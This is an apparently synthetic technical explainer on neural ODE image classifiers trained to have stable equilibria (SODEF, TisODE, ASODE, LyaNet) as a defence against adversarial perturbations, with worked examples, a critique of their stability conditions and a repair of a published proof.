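# Lyapunov-stable equilibria as an adversarial defense for neural ODE classifiers

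## What is a neural ODE classifier, and what would stable equilibria add?

A neural ODE classifier is an image classifier that uses an ordinary differential equation (ODE) with a learned right-hand side. A network turns the image into a list of numbers, the numbers evolve under the ODE for some time, and a last layer predicts the class from the result. Since about 2021, several research groups have tried to train the ODE to have stable equilibria, or resting points, that correspond to the classes. They aim to protect against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to make the classifier err. If such a change pushes the numbers slightly off course, the ODE should bring them back.

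### Adversarial perturbations

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that adding a hardly perceptible perturbation to an image could make a network misclassify it. The perturbation was found by maximizing the network's prediction error, and the same one could fool a different network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the weakness to the largely linear behavior of neural networks, which lets thousands of small pixel changes, each chosen to increase the error, add up to a large change in the output.

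Adversarial examples can arise without training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, under mild assumptions, convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d from an input x with d entries, and that a single gradient step finds them. A 32×32 color image has d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55, so, ignoring constants, the change is about a fiftieth of ‖x‖.

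To make "small" precise, we choose a norm and a perturbation budget ε, and let the attacker replace x with x + δ for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. These images form the ε-ball around x. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 color photographs in ten classes, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set the budgets of their public leaderboard at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, on pixel values from 0 to 1. A change can meet the ℓ∞ budget and still exceed the ℓ2 budget, since shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

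Ideally, researchers would report the share of test images that the model classifies correctly for every δ in the ball. Computing that share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, so researchers run an attack and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share, called robust accuracy, is an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack can only lower it. Certified accuracy, which is established by proof, is a lower bound. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients, and the fourth, Square, uses only the model's outputs.

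The best-tested defense is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboards. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the most robust one has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the average over 98 models is 87.49% and 53.44%. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images. The most robust model is therefore about six points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended one, and it loses another 18 points under attack. This leaves plenty of room for a defense that works through the structure of the network instead.

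### The three parts of the classifier

The neural ODE comes from Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. Their starting point was the residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the current state:

h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, θ_t).

This is also one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. With more layers and smaller steps, the limit is

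dh/dt = f(h, t, θ),

and the layer's output is the state at some time T. A numerical solver computes it, evaluating f as often as the required precision demands. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues' version made 0.42% errors with 0.22 million parameters, against 0.41% with 0.60 million for the residual network it replaced. They also showed how to differentiate through the solver by running a second equation backward in time. Training needs those gradients, and so does an attacker.

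The classifiers with stable equilibria put such a layer near the end of the network. In the notation of Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, whose design goes by the name SODEF, a feature extractor h maps the image to a starting state z(0) = h(x). The state then follows

dz/dt = f(z)

until time T. A final linear layer V turns z(T) into one score per class, Vᵀz(T), and the largest score wins. In one of their CIFAR-10 models 3,072 pixel values become 640 features and then ten scores. The function f does not depend on time, so a state where f vanishes is a resting place for good. (LyaNet, a design from the following year, also allows f to depend on the image and on time.)

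The attacker changes x, in input space. The differential equation runs in feature space and receives only whatever h has made of the change.

A neural ODE is not automatically robust. Under the usual smoothness conditions, trajectories that start at different states never meet, and the case for the robustness of an earlier design, TisODE, rested partly on this property. Kang and colleagues give the counterexample f = 0, where no trajectories cross but every state stands still, so a perturbation is the same size at time T as at the start. Ordinary training does not guarantee stability either. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022) note in *LyaNet* that the usual loss depends only on the final prediction and does not penalize the states in between. In their two-dimensional toy problem, a standard neural ODE learned dynamics that pointed toward the wrong class in places, although its accuracy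 was almost the same as a stable model's.

### Equilibria, stability and basins

An equilibrium is a state z* with f(z*) = 0. Tedrake (2009), in *The Simple Pendulum*, a chapter of lecture notes on robotics, distinguishes three grades of stability:

- z* is Lyapunov-stable if nearby states stay nearby: for every radius r > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a trajectory starting within δ of z* remains within r of it forever.
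- It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to z*.
- It is exponentially stable if they converge at least at a fixed exponential rate, so that ‖z(t) − z*‖ ≤ C e^(−αt) for some positive constants C and α.

Each grade of stability implies the one before it, but not the reverse. A frictionless pendulum released near its lowest point keeps swinging around that point without settling there, so the equilibrium is Lyapunov-stable but not asymptotically stable. Solutions of dz/dt = −z³ do settle at 0, but more slowly than any decaying exponential, so that equilibrium is asymptotically stable but not exponentially stable.

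Lyapunov stability in the textbook sense, the weakest grade, is useless for a defense. If f = 0, every state is Lyapunov-stable, but no perturbation ever shrinks. The argument Kang and colleagues make relies on at least convergence to the equilibrium. They use "Lyapunov-stable" for equilibria that meet a stricter condition, the eigenvalue test below, which yields exponential stability.

The basin of attraction of z* is the set of all starting states that converge to it. Two basins cannot overlap, since a trajectory cannot have two limits. Mapping a basin exactly is usually infeasible in many dimensions, but part of it can be established with a Lyapunov function, a function W that is zero at z*, positive elsewhere and strictly decreasing along trajectories, so that ∇W · f < 0 away from z*. If W has these properties throughout a region, and a bounded sublevel set {z : W(z) ≤ c} around z* fits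 inside that region, then the whole sublevel set belongs to the basin, because W decreases along any trajectory that starts there and the trajectory therefore cannot leave.

The result is an inner estimate and can be much smaller than the true basin. Novozhilov (2017), in *Lyapunov functions*, works through a two-dimensional system in which a natural choice of W guarantees only an ellipse with half-axes of about 0.47 and 0.67, while the numerically computed basin is far larger.

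The eigenvalue test is much cheaper. Take the Jacobian of f at z*, the matrix A of its partial derivatives. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real part, z* is exponentially stable. Novozhilov's proof also exposes the limits of the test. Write u = z − z*, so that

du/dt = Au + g(u),

where the remainder g(u) shrinks faster than u near the equilibrium. The condition on the eigenvalues ensures that some positive definite matrix B solves AᵀB + BA = −I, where I is the identity matrix. With W = uᵀBu as the candidate Lyapunov function,

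dW/dt = −‖u‖² + 2uᵀBg(u).

Close to z*, the first term dominates and W decreases. Farther out, the second term may dominate, at a distance that depends on g and can't be determined from the eigenvalues of A. The test therefore guarantees that some radius of attraction exists, but not how large it is.

How open is easy to see in one dimension. The equation

du/dt = −2u(1 − u²/r²)

has a stable equilibrium at 0 with eigenvalue −2, whatever the value of r. It also has unstable equilibria at ±r, and these bound the basin. Set r to a million or to a millionth, and the eigenvalue is the same.

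### A one-dimensional example

The equation dz/dt = z − z³ is about the smallest system with a stable equilibrium for each of two classes. The right-hand side factors as z(1 − z)(1 + z), so the equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. University of Arizona's *MAT244H1F1*, a midterm solution, determines their stability from the sign of the right-hand side between them. The state rises when z is between 0 and 1 and falls when z is above 1, so 1 attracts from both sides. By symmetry, −1 also attracts, and 0 repels. The eigenvalue test gives the same result, since the slope 1 − 3z² is −2 at ±1 and +1 at 0. All positive numbers are therefore in the basin of 1 and all negative numbers in the basin of −1, with the unstable point 0 as the border.

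An exact solution exists too, and NTNU's *TFY4305 solutions exercise set 1* (2014) gives it in an equivalent form. The substitution w = 1/z² turns the equation into dw/dt = 2 − 2w, so w − 1 decays like e^(−2t). Translating back, with z₀ for the starting state,

z(T) = z₀ / √(z₀² + (1 − z₀²)e^(−2T)).

Starting from z₀ = 0.1, the state reaches 0.26 at T = 1 and 0.998 at T = 5.

| Start z₀ | State at T = 1 | State at T = 5 |
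|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.829 |
| −0.1 | −0.26 | −0.998 |

Suppose positive values mean "cat" and negative values mean "dog". A clean cat image has the feature 0.9, and an attack lowers it to 0.5. The gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.14 at T = 1 and to less than 0.0001 at T = 5, so the last layer receives nearly the same number for both images. Now suppose the clean feature is 0.1 and the attacked one is −0.1. This gap is half as wide, but it grows to 0.53 at T = 1 and to almost 2 at T = 5. The equation shrinks differences within a basin but magnifies those that cross the border. Convergence is also slower from points near the border, as the start at 0.01 shows.

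### The argument for the defense

The strongest argument for stable equilibria assumes that a clean image and its attacked copy have features in the basin of the same asymptotically stable equilibrium z*, and that the final layer assigns the right class, with some margin, at z*. Both trajectories then converge to z*, so for large enough T the final layer receives nearly the same vector from both and classifies the attacked image correctly. This holds however the attacker finds the perturbation, including by methods not yet invented. There is no comparable argument for adversarial training. If the equilibrium is exponentially stable, the rate of convergence also indicates how long the equation has to run.

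This is mathematically correct. Kang and colleagues state a local version, in which there is a δ > 0 such that any state starting within δ of the equilibrium converges to it, so a small enough perturbation fades and the layer acts "like a noise filter". But the existence of a δ is no advantage over ordinary networks, because any continuous classifier whose top score is strictly higher than the others keeps its label throughout some ball around the image. In the random networks of Daniely and Mehalel, these balls are tiny. A stable equilibrium helps only if it makes the ball larger, and the eigenvalue test cannot establish that.

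Two questions remain. The first is whether the clean and attacked features share a basin. That depends on where training has placed the features and the boundaries between basins, and a favorable Jacobian at the equilibrium determines neither. The second is how far the attacker must move the image in pixel space to push its features out of the basin.

In the one-dimensional example, the solution z(T) always has the same sign as z₀, so a classifier that reads the sign gives the same label with or without the differential equation. An attack succeeds exactly when it pushes z₀ past 0, which from 0.5 takes a shift of just over 0.5 in feature space. Depending on how sensitive the feature extractor is to its input, producing that shift could require visibly distorting the image or only a change no one would notice. The stability of the equilibria at ±1 does not affect that sensitivity.

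## How does SODEF train features to lie near stable equilibria?

Ordinary training does not place an image's features near a stable equilibrium, so SODEF adds loss terms that constrain f and its Jacobian at the features. These terms address a weakness in an earlier design, TisODE, whose extra loss term required only that the state stop moving.

### TisODE's steady-state penalty

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, found that neural ODE classifiers withstood noise and gradient attacks better than convolutional networks of about the same size. They attributed this to trajectories never crossing. In one dimension, a trajectory that starts between two neighbors stays between them, so it also ends between them. But the neighbors may end far apart, as trajectories starting at 0.1 and −0.1 do under dz/dt = z − z³. In two or more dimensions,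 the neighbors don't confine the trajectory, because it can go around them.

To strengthen the effect, Yan and colleagues looked for a bound on the gap between neighboring trajectories. Grönwall's inequality supplies one: the gap at time T is at most e^(LT) times the initial gap, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, an upper bound on how much f can change per unit change of the state. Since L is hard to control directly, they removed the time dependence from f and added a penalty on late movement,

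L_ss = Σ_i ‖ ∫_T^{2T} |f(z_i(t))| dt ‖,

where i runs over the training images and the absolute value applies to each entry of f. The network reads out the state at T = 1, and the penalty, with weight 0.1, measures how far the state would still travel by time 2. The resulting design is the time-invariant steady neural ODE, or TisODE.

The reasoning behind the penalty covers only perturbations that move the starting point along the clean trajectory, to the state z(T′) that the clean image reaches at time T′. Because f does not depend on time, the perturbed trajectory is then the clean one running T′ ahead, and it ends at z(T + T′). The distance between this endpoint and z(T) is at most the integral in the penalty. But an attacker has no reason to push the features along the trajectory, which is only one direction in a space of 640 features, and the argument gives no bound for the other 639.

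The case f = 0, which Kang and colleagues raised against the non-crossing argument, is also a problem for the penalty, because L_ss is then zero, its minimum. The penalty also had little measured benefit. Under PGD, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, Yan and colleagues' ordinary neural ODE kept 13.0% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and TisODE kept 13.2%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures at 5/255 were 27.2% and 28.2%. The convolutional networks scored 0.0% on MNIST and 14.0% on SVHN, so most of TisODE's advantage over them came from the neural ODE rather than the penalty.

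### Three conditions on the equation

SODEF keeps the idea that f should be small at the features and adds two conditions that f = 0 fails. Write A for the Jacobian of f at the starting state z(0) = h(x), and E for the average over the features of all images. Kang and colleagues require

E‖f(z(0))‖ < η,

E[A_ii] < 0 for every i,

E[|A_ii| − Σ_{j≠i} |A_ij|] > 0 for every i,

where η is a small tolerance. In words, the features should be nearly at rest, the diagonal entries of the Jacobian should be negative, and each diagonal entry should outweigh the rest of its row. Mathematicians call a matrix with this last property strictly diagonally dominant.

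The conditions on A stand in for the eigenvalue test. Computing the eigenvalues of a 640×640 matrix for every image during training would be expensive, whereas sums of its entries are cheap once the matrix is available. The link between the two is the Levy–Desplanques theorem, which has a short proof. Let λ be an eigenvalue of A with eigenvector v, and let v_i be the entry of v with the largest absolute value. Row i of the equation Av = λv is

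(λ − A_ii) v_i = Σ_{j≠i} A_ij v_j.

Divide by v_i. Each ratio v_j/v_i has absolute value at most 1, so

|λ − A_ii| ≤ Σ_{j≠i} |A_ij| < |A_ii|.

The eigenvalue is therefore closer to the negative number A_ii than zero is, so it lies in the left half of the complex plane. A matrix can also have all its eigenvalues there without being diagonally dominant. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 5) and (0, −1) has −1 as its only eigenvalue, but the off-diagonal entry in its first row is five times the size of the diagonal one. SODEF therefore excludes some stable equations in exchange for a test that is easy to compute. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration* (2026) lists SODEF with later work that also controls a network's stability through the eigenvalues of its Jacobian.

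### The loss and the training schedule

Training cannot impose the three conditions exactly, so Kang and colleagues turn them into penalties. For each training image with label y, the loss is

ℓ(Vᵀz(T), y) + α₁‖f(z(0))‖ + α₂ exp(Σ_i A_ii) + α₃ exp(Σ_i (−|A_ii| + Σ_{j≠i} |A_ij|)),

where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = α₃ = 0.05. The exponentials stop the optimizer from lowering the loss without limit by making the diagonal ever more negative, since an exponential can't fall below zero.

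In the main experiments, f consists of two fully connected layers. For the first 30 epochs (passes through the training data), Kang and colleagues freeze f and train the feature extractor with the cross-entropy loss alone. They then train for another 120 epochs with the full loss. SODEF can also be added to an already trained classifier. In their released code, the extractor comes from an adversarially trained network whose weights stay frozen, and only the new layers on top are trained. Because the extractor's features are fixed, training has to place the equilibria of f near them.

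The conditions can hold, and the loss can be small, even when the Jacobian at some features has an unstable direction. The conditions apply to each row of the Jacobian separately, but only on average over the features. A diagonal entry that equals −3 at half of the features and +1 at the other half has an average of −1 and passes. The loss handles this case better because it applies the exponentials to each image before averaging. But it adds up all the rows first, so strongly stable rows can offset an unstable one. For example, a 3×3 Jacobian with −5, −5 and +1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere gives sums of −9 and −11 in the two exponentials, and the weighted penalties total less than 0.00001. A perturbation along the third coordinate still grows, and if the Jacobian were constant, it would be 148 times as large by T = 5, the integration time in many of the experiments.

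The trained models seem to have avoided this. In their supplement, Kang and colleagues plot the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at z(0). All of SODEF's eigenvalues have negative real parts, while many of those of an ordinary neural ODE do not. This is good evidence that the penalties change the local dynamics in the intended direction, but it doesn't show how the equation behaves further from the features.

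### The maximally separated final layer

If two classes had equilibria close together, their basins would have to be narrow between them. To keep the classes apart, Kang and colleagues fix the final layer V before training. Its columns v₁, …, v_k, one for each class, are unit vectors that point as far from each other as possible. The cross-entropy loss then pushes the final state of a class-l image toward the direction of v_l.

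How far apart can k directions be? Let a be the largest cosine between any two of them. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖v₁ + … + v_k‖² ≤ k + k(k − 1)a,

and hence a ≥ 1/(1 − k). Kang and colleagues show that some set of vectors attains this value whenever the feature space has at least k dimensions. To build one, they write down the k×k matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/(1 − k) elsewhere, and factor it into inner products. For two classes the vectors are opposite, and for three they form angles of 120°. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle about 96°, and for a hundred it is barely more than a right angle.

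Ten perpendicular vectors would therefore be almost as good, because the tips of two unit vectors are 1.41 apart when the vectors are perpendicular and 1.49 apart in V, only 5% farther. A comparison in the supplement fits this. With small models of ten features on CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues measured 5.6% accuracy under PGD with a trainable final layer, 24.7% with a fixed random perpendicular one and 29.2% with V. Most of the gain came from fixing the layer, and the remaining 4.5 points are not much larger than the differences of up to 3 points between repeated runs.

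The layer V also helped models without SODEF's penalties. When Kang and colleagues added it to an ordinary neural ODE for CIFAR-10, accuracy under a single-step gradient attack rose from 12.9% to 47.6%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 87.0% to 85.0%. Under PGD, accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 14.7%.

Equilibria must be far apart to have large basins, but separating them does not guarantee large basins. A ball centered on one equilibrium and contained in its basin cannot include another equilibrium, so its radius cannot exceed the distance between the two. That distance sets no lower limit on the radius, because the basin's boundary may run right next to the equilibrium.

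### Can every feature be an equilibrium?

A single function f can make every feature in a finite training set a stable equilibrium. Given finitely many distinct points and any matrix for each, there is a continuously differentiable f that vanishes at every point and has the chosen matrix as its Jacobian there. Kang and colleagues derive this from the Whitney extension theorem, which extends suitable functions from a closed set to the whole space. Choosing diagonally dominant matrices with negative diagonals makes the equilibria stable. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, f could have 50,000 such equilibria, each with its own basin, and the construction does not determine where the features of a test image would go.

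Lemma 3 shows that this cannot extend to all possible images if their features fill an open region. If f is zero at almost every feature, then by continuity it is zero throughout the region. Its Jacobian and all the Jacobian's eigenvalues are therefore zero there, so the eigenvalue test cannot establish stability. A stable equilibrium in SODEF's sense must also attract nearby points, which is impossible if those points are equilibria themselves.

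Kang and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result in Theorem 4. They assume that the images form a compact set, that the feature extractor is continuous and injective (it never gives two images the same features), and that the sets of features E₁, …, E_L of the L classes do not overlap. They also assume that the features do not follow a continuous uniform distribution, though their proof never uses this. The theorem states that for every tolerance η > 0, some f satisfies all three conditions and has at least one stable equilibrium in each class's set of features.

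### A gap in the proof, and a repair

The proof in the supplement picks a point z_l in each E_l and sets

f(z) = −β(z − z_l) for z in E_l,

with a small β > 0. This equation pulls every state of class l straight toward z_l. Its Jacobian is −β times the identity matrix, so the diagonal is negative and dominates, and a small enough β brings ‖f‖ below any tolerance.

As written, Kang and colleagues' proof works only for special arrangements of the classes, because it builds f one coordinate at a time, with the i-th component of f depending only on the i-th coordinate of z. For example, the features of two classes might fill two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centered at (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). The discs do not touch, but both contain points whose first coordinate is 0.8. With z₁ and z₂ at the centers, the first component of f at those points would have to be −0.8β for one class and +0.7β for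 the other, which is impossible because it depends only on the first coordinate. Moving the equilibria within the discs does not help. Wherever two classes share a value of some coordinate, the construction requires z₁ and z₂ to agree in that coordinate. Here the classes overlap in both coordinates, so z₁ and z₂ would have to be the same point.

The theorem is still true, because the proof can be repaired by defining f separately on each class, as a function of the whole vector z. Compact sets that do not overlap are a positive distance apart, so each E_l has a surrounding zone that keeps clear of the other classes. We can set f to −β(z − z_l) throughout the zone around E_l and join the zones with any smooth function. The Jacobian at every feature is still −β times the identity, and no coordinate causes a conflict. The published proof needs z_l to lie in the interior of E_l, but the repaired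 version does not, which matters if the features form a thin sheet with no interior.

### How much the theorem gives

Theorem 4 shows that suitable equations exist, but an equation can satisfy the conditions without having any equilibrium, stable or not. One example, for a single feature between 0 and 1, is f(z) = (η/2)e^(−z). This function stays below η, its slope is negative everywhere, and its Jacobian has no off-diagonal entries for the diagonal to dominate, so all three conditions hold. But f is always positive, so it has no equilibrium and every state increases forever.

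The conditions also do not tie equilibria to classes. The equation dz/dt = −β(z − c), with one fixed point c for all images, satisfies them whenever β is small enough. Every state moves toward c, so after a long time the final layer receives the same vector for cats and dogs. Only the cross-entropy term counteracts this, and its effect may be weak at a finite T. The small ten-feature models in the supplement used dz/dt = −CCᵀz with a trainable matrix C, which sends every state to the origin. For any fixed T, solving this equation multiplies the features by a fixed matrix. The model with this equation and the layer V still withstood PGD better than one without the stability constraint (29.2% against 18.8%), so that gain cannot have come from separate basins for the classes.

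The theorem also does not guarantee a strong pull toward the equilibria. Under f = −β(z − z_l), a perturbation that stays in the zone of class l is multiplied by e^(−βT). For β = 0.01 and T = 5, this shrinks it by 5%. Halving it in the same time would take a β of about 0.14. But the theorem allows β to be as small as the tolerance η requires, and if the features lie at an average distance D from their equilibria, the first condition requires β < η/D. A strong pull is therefore compatible with a tight tolerance only if the features of each class already lie close to z_l.

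The three stability terms in the loss also favor a weak pull toward the equilibrium. For 640 features and f = −β(z − z_l), the sum in each exponential is −640β. At β = 0.01, the two weighted exponentials together come to less than 0.0002, against 0.1 for f = 0, so a stronger pull would barely reduce them further. Meanwhile, the term α₁‖f(z(0))‖ adds βD to the loss. Together, the three terms are smallest at β = ln(64/D)/640. For D = 1 this is 0.0065, which shrinks a perturbation by only 3% in five units of time, too little to be useful. The cross-entropy term may favor faster dynamics, and the trained networks are not restricted to this simple form.

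Finally, the theorem gives no radius for the basin of attraction. The proof puts almost no constraint on f outside the features of clean images, where the features of attacked images can lie. Even a clean feature may fail to reach z_l, since the straight path toward it can leave the zone of class l if the zone is curved. Kang and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that an exact bound on the tolerable perturbation is hard to derive because it depends on the dataset and the model's parameters, and they turn to experiments.

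### Can the feature extractor be injective?

The assumption that no two images share the same features looks doubtful for a network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, and it is false if the images include everything an attacker can produce. For any image x with no pixel at the limits of its range, and any small radius r, there are two opposite images x + δ and x − δ, at ℓ2 distance r from x, with identical features. This follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, by which every continuous map from a sphere in 641-dimensional space to 640 numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points.

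The assumption could hold for clean images alone. Natural photographs may form a set of much lower dimension than 3,072, and any compact set of dimension m can be mapped continuously and injectively into a space of 2m + 1 dimensions. The 640 features would be enough for m up to 319.

The proof of Theorem 4, however, needs the features of different classes not to overlap, rather than injectivity. The choice of images matters more for this condition. If the set contains only clean images, the assumption allows an attacked cat to have the same features as a clean dog. If it also contains every attacked image with its correct label, the assumption requires the extractor to already separate attacked cats from dogs. A classifier that assigns each feature vector to the class whose feature set contains it would then be robust without any differential equation.

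### ASODE: running the equation on the image

Li, Zou and Liu (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System*, extend SODEF to equations that depend explicitly on time, and remove the feature extractor that precedes the equation. Their design, ASODE, starts from the image itself, z(0) = x, and evolves it by dz/dt = f(z, t) until time T, when an ordinary classifier labels the result. Each clean image should be an asymptotically stable equilibrium, so that the equation moves a perturbed copy back toward the clean image before classification.

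The ASODE paper argues that SODEF handles only equations without explicit time dependence, that Lyapunov stability only keeps a perturbation bounded, and that SODEF's equation may converge to the wrong features if the extractor supplies wrong ones. The second criticism applies to the textbook definition of Lyapunov stability, but not to Kang and colleagues' stricter one. The third is sound, and ASODE's answer is attractive because, with the equation in input space, the size of a basin of attraction would translate directly into a perturbation budget. But the Jacobian is then much larger, with 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image instead of about 410,000 for 640 features.

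ASODE's main theorem does not give that size. The theorem is that if all clean images are asymptotically stable equilibria, there is a δ > 0 such that every image within δ of a clean one converges to a clean image. The proof, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System (Appendix)*, restates the definition of asymptotic stability, which gives a separate δ for each image. With infinitely many images, there may be no single δ that works for all of them. More seriously, Li and colleagues also assume that each clean image lies in a small ball of clean images with the same label. If all of these are equilibria, every image in the ball stays where it is, so its neighbors cannot converge to it. No equation can therefore satisfy the theorem's premise, which is the same obstacle as in Kang and colleagues' Lemma 3.

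The new mathematics in ASODE concerns time dependence. An equation can be unstable even if, with the time frozen at any single value, it would be stable. Li and colleagues adapt a textbook theorem that excludes this when f changes slowly. Let x* be an equilibrium at all times, and suppose that every frozen version of the equation satisfies

‖z(t) − x*‖ ≤ μ‖z(0) − x*‖e^(−αt)

for all starting states. Suppose also that the norm of the Jacobian is at most M, and that f changes over time at a rate of at most κ‖z − x*‖. Then x* is exponentially stable if, for some p > 1 + M/α,

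κ < α[(p − 1)α − M] / (pμ^p).

This can be a severe restriction. For α = 1, μ = 2 and M = 5, the best choice of p allows κ to be only about 0.001, so the equation is nearly independent of time. The theorem also requires the frozen equations to converge to x* from every starting state, which rules out a second equilibrium, although ASODE should have an equilibrium for every clean image. A version of the theorem restricted to a neighborhood of x* would avoid this contradiction, but the size of the neighborhood would again be unknown.

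To make the frozen equations stable, Li and colleagues use the same diagonal conditions as SODEF. They misstate the Levy–Desplanques theorem by allowing the diagonal entries to be zero and merely equal to the sum of the rest of the row. The zero matrix meets these conditions, but its eigenvalues are not negative. Their optimization problem correctly uses strict conditions, but the loss they derive from it ignores the sign of the diagonal entries. SODEF penalizes exp(Σ_i A_ii), whereas ASODE penalizes exp(−Σ_i |A_ii|), which is small for large diagonal entries of either sign. As a result, the equation dz/dt = z − x, which drives every perturbation away from the clean image x, scores exactly as well on all the stability terms as dz/dt = −(z − x), which removes the perturbation.

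The loss contains one more term, which does distinguish the two. It compares the clean image x with the state at time T, for trajectories that start at x and at points sampled from a ball around x. This trains the equation as an ordinary denoiser, using noisy images paired with the clean ones they came from. Li and colleagues train the equation for 50 epochs, then freeze it and train the classifier for another 100. Under PGD, they report accuracies less than two points above SODEF's, a smaller difference than Kang and colleagues saw between runs of a single design.

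## How does LyaNet make the loss fall along the trajectory?

LyaNet, by Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, trains the equation so that the classification loss falls at a set rate throughout the run, from t = 0 to t = 1. The loss serves as the Lyapunov function, so as it falls, the state moves toward a confident correct answer. SODEF and ASODE instead apply the loss only to the final state, and constrain the equation at or around clean data.

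### Every image starts at the same state

LyaNet's equation is

dz/dt = f(z, x, t), with z(0) = 0,

where x is the image. The general form allows the starting state to depend on x, but both training algorithms fix it at zero for every image. In the CIFAR-10 model, ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, processes the image and helps to determine the right-hand side. The state consists of ten numbers, one per class.

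In SODEF, an attack moves the starting state, and the clean and attacked features then follow the same equation, whereas in LyaNet the attack changes the equation and leaves the starting state the same. If we picture f as an arrow at every state, showing where the state goes next and how fast, then changing the image changes the arrows. This disturbance acts during the whole run, so its effect does not fade the way the effect of a displaced starting point does.

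A stable equilibrium doesn't by itself make a classifier robust when the dynamics f depend on the image, because an attack can move the equilibrium. For example, let dz/dt = a(x) − z, where a(x) is a single feature of the image x, positive for cats and negative for dogs. Every state converges exponentially to the equilibrium a(x). If an attack changes a from 0.1 to −0.1, the equilibrium moves to the dog side, and the state converges there just as reliably. A robustness guarantee for LyaNet therefore has to limit how much a change in the image can change f.

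### Penalizing a loss that falls too slowly

For an image with label y, let W(z) be the cross-entropy loss that the classifier would have if the equation stopped at z. If the state holds the class scores directly, then

W(z) = −log p_y, with p_y = e^(z_y) / Σ_i e^(z_i),

where p_y is the probability assigned to the right class and log is the natural logarithm. Along a trajectory, W changes at the rate ∇W · f. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues want

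∇W · f(z, x, t) ≤ −κW(z)

for a chosen rate κ > 0, and penalize any shortfall with the pointwise Lyapunov loss

max{0, ∇W · f(z, x, t) + κW(z)}.

For example, with κ = 1 and W = 2, the loss should fall at a rate of at least 2. The penalty is 0.5 if it falls at only 1.5, and zero if it falls at 3.

LyaNet starts with a given function W, and training must find a differential equation that makes W decrease, whereas a textbook stability problem starts with the equation and looks for a Lyapunov function. Control engineers call such a W a control Lyapunov function, and here the network's weights act as the controls.

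The full Lyapunov loss integrates the pointwise loss along each training image's trajectory and averages over the images. According to Theorem 2, if it is zero, every training image satisfies

W(z(t)) ≤ W(z(0)) e^(−κt).

The pointwise loss is continuous and never negative, so if its integral is zero, the loss is zero at every moment. The derivative of e^(κt)W is then e^(κt)(dW/dt + κW) ≤ 0, so e^(κt)W never exceeds its starting value. If the ten classes start with equal scores, W(z(0)) = log 10 ≈ 2.30. For κ = 3, the loss at t = 1 is then at most about 0.11, and the right class has a probability of at least 89%. The bound holds at every t, so it also limits the loss when integration stops early.

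Theorem 2 also states that W meets the condition for a control Lyapunov function, which must hold at every state. This does not follow, because the integral covers only states on the trajectories. The gap is harmless for clean training images, but it can matter for attacked images, because their states leave the clean trajectory.

### Two ways to sample states

For each training image, the Monte Carlo algorithm draws states and times at random, computes the pointwise loss at each sample and takes a gradient step. It doesn't need to solve the equation during training, and it can process all the samples in parallel. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found that 500 samples per image were enough for a state with 100 entries.

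LyaNet draws the states from a cube in which every entry lies between −s and s. The value of s is chosen so that the corner with score s for the right class and −s for the others has a loss of e^(−κ). With ten classes and κ = 1, this gives s ≈ 1.5. Every trajectory starts at the origin, but in high dimensions almost all of a cube's volume is far from it. In such cases, LyaNet first draws a radius uniformly and then a random direction, which puts more samples near the origin. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, object that a region fixed in advance often constrains the equation too much or too little.

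The second algorithm is for states with hundreds of thousands of entries, where random samples would hardly ever land near a trajectory. It solves the equation for each training image and checks the loss at evenly spaced times t₀, t₁, …, penalizing violations of

W(z(t_j)) ≤ (1 − κ) W(z(t_{j−1})).

In this formula, κ is the fraction by which the loss must fall in each step. It has to be below 1, because κ = 1 would require the loss to reach zero in a single step.

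When Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested LyaNet against attacks, only the Monte Carlo version improved robustness. They suspect that the second algorithm's time steps were too coarse. Another plausible reason is that this algorithm checks only clean trajectories, so it ignores the states an attack leads to.

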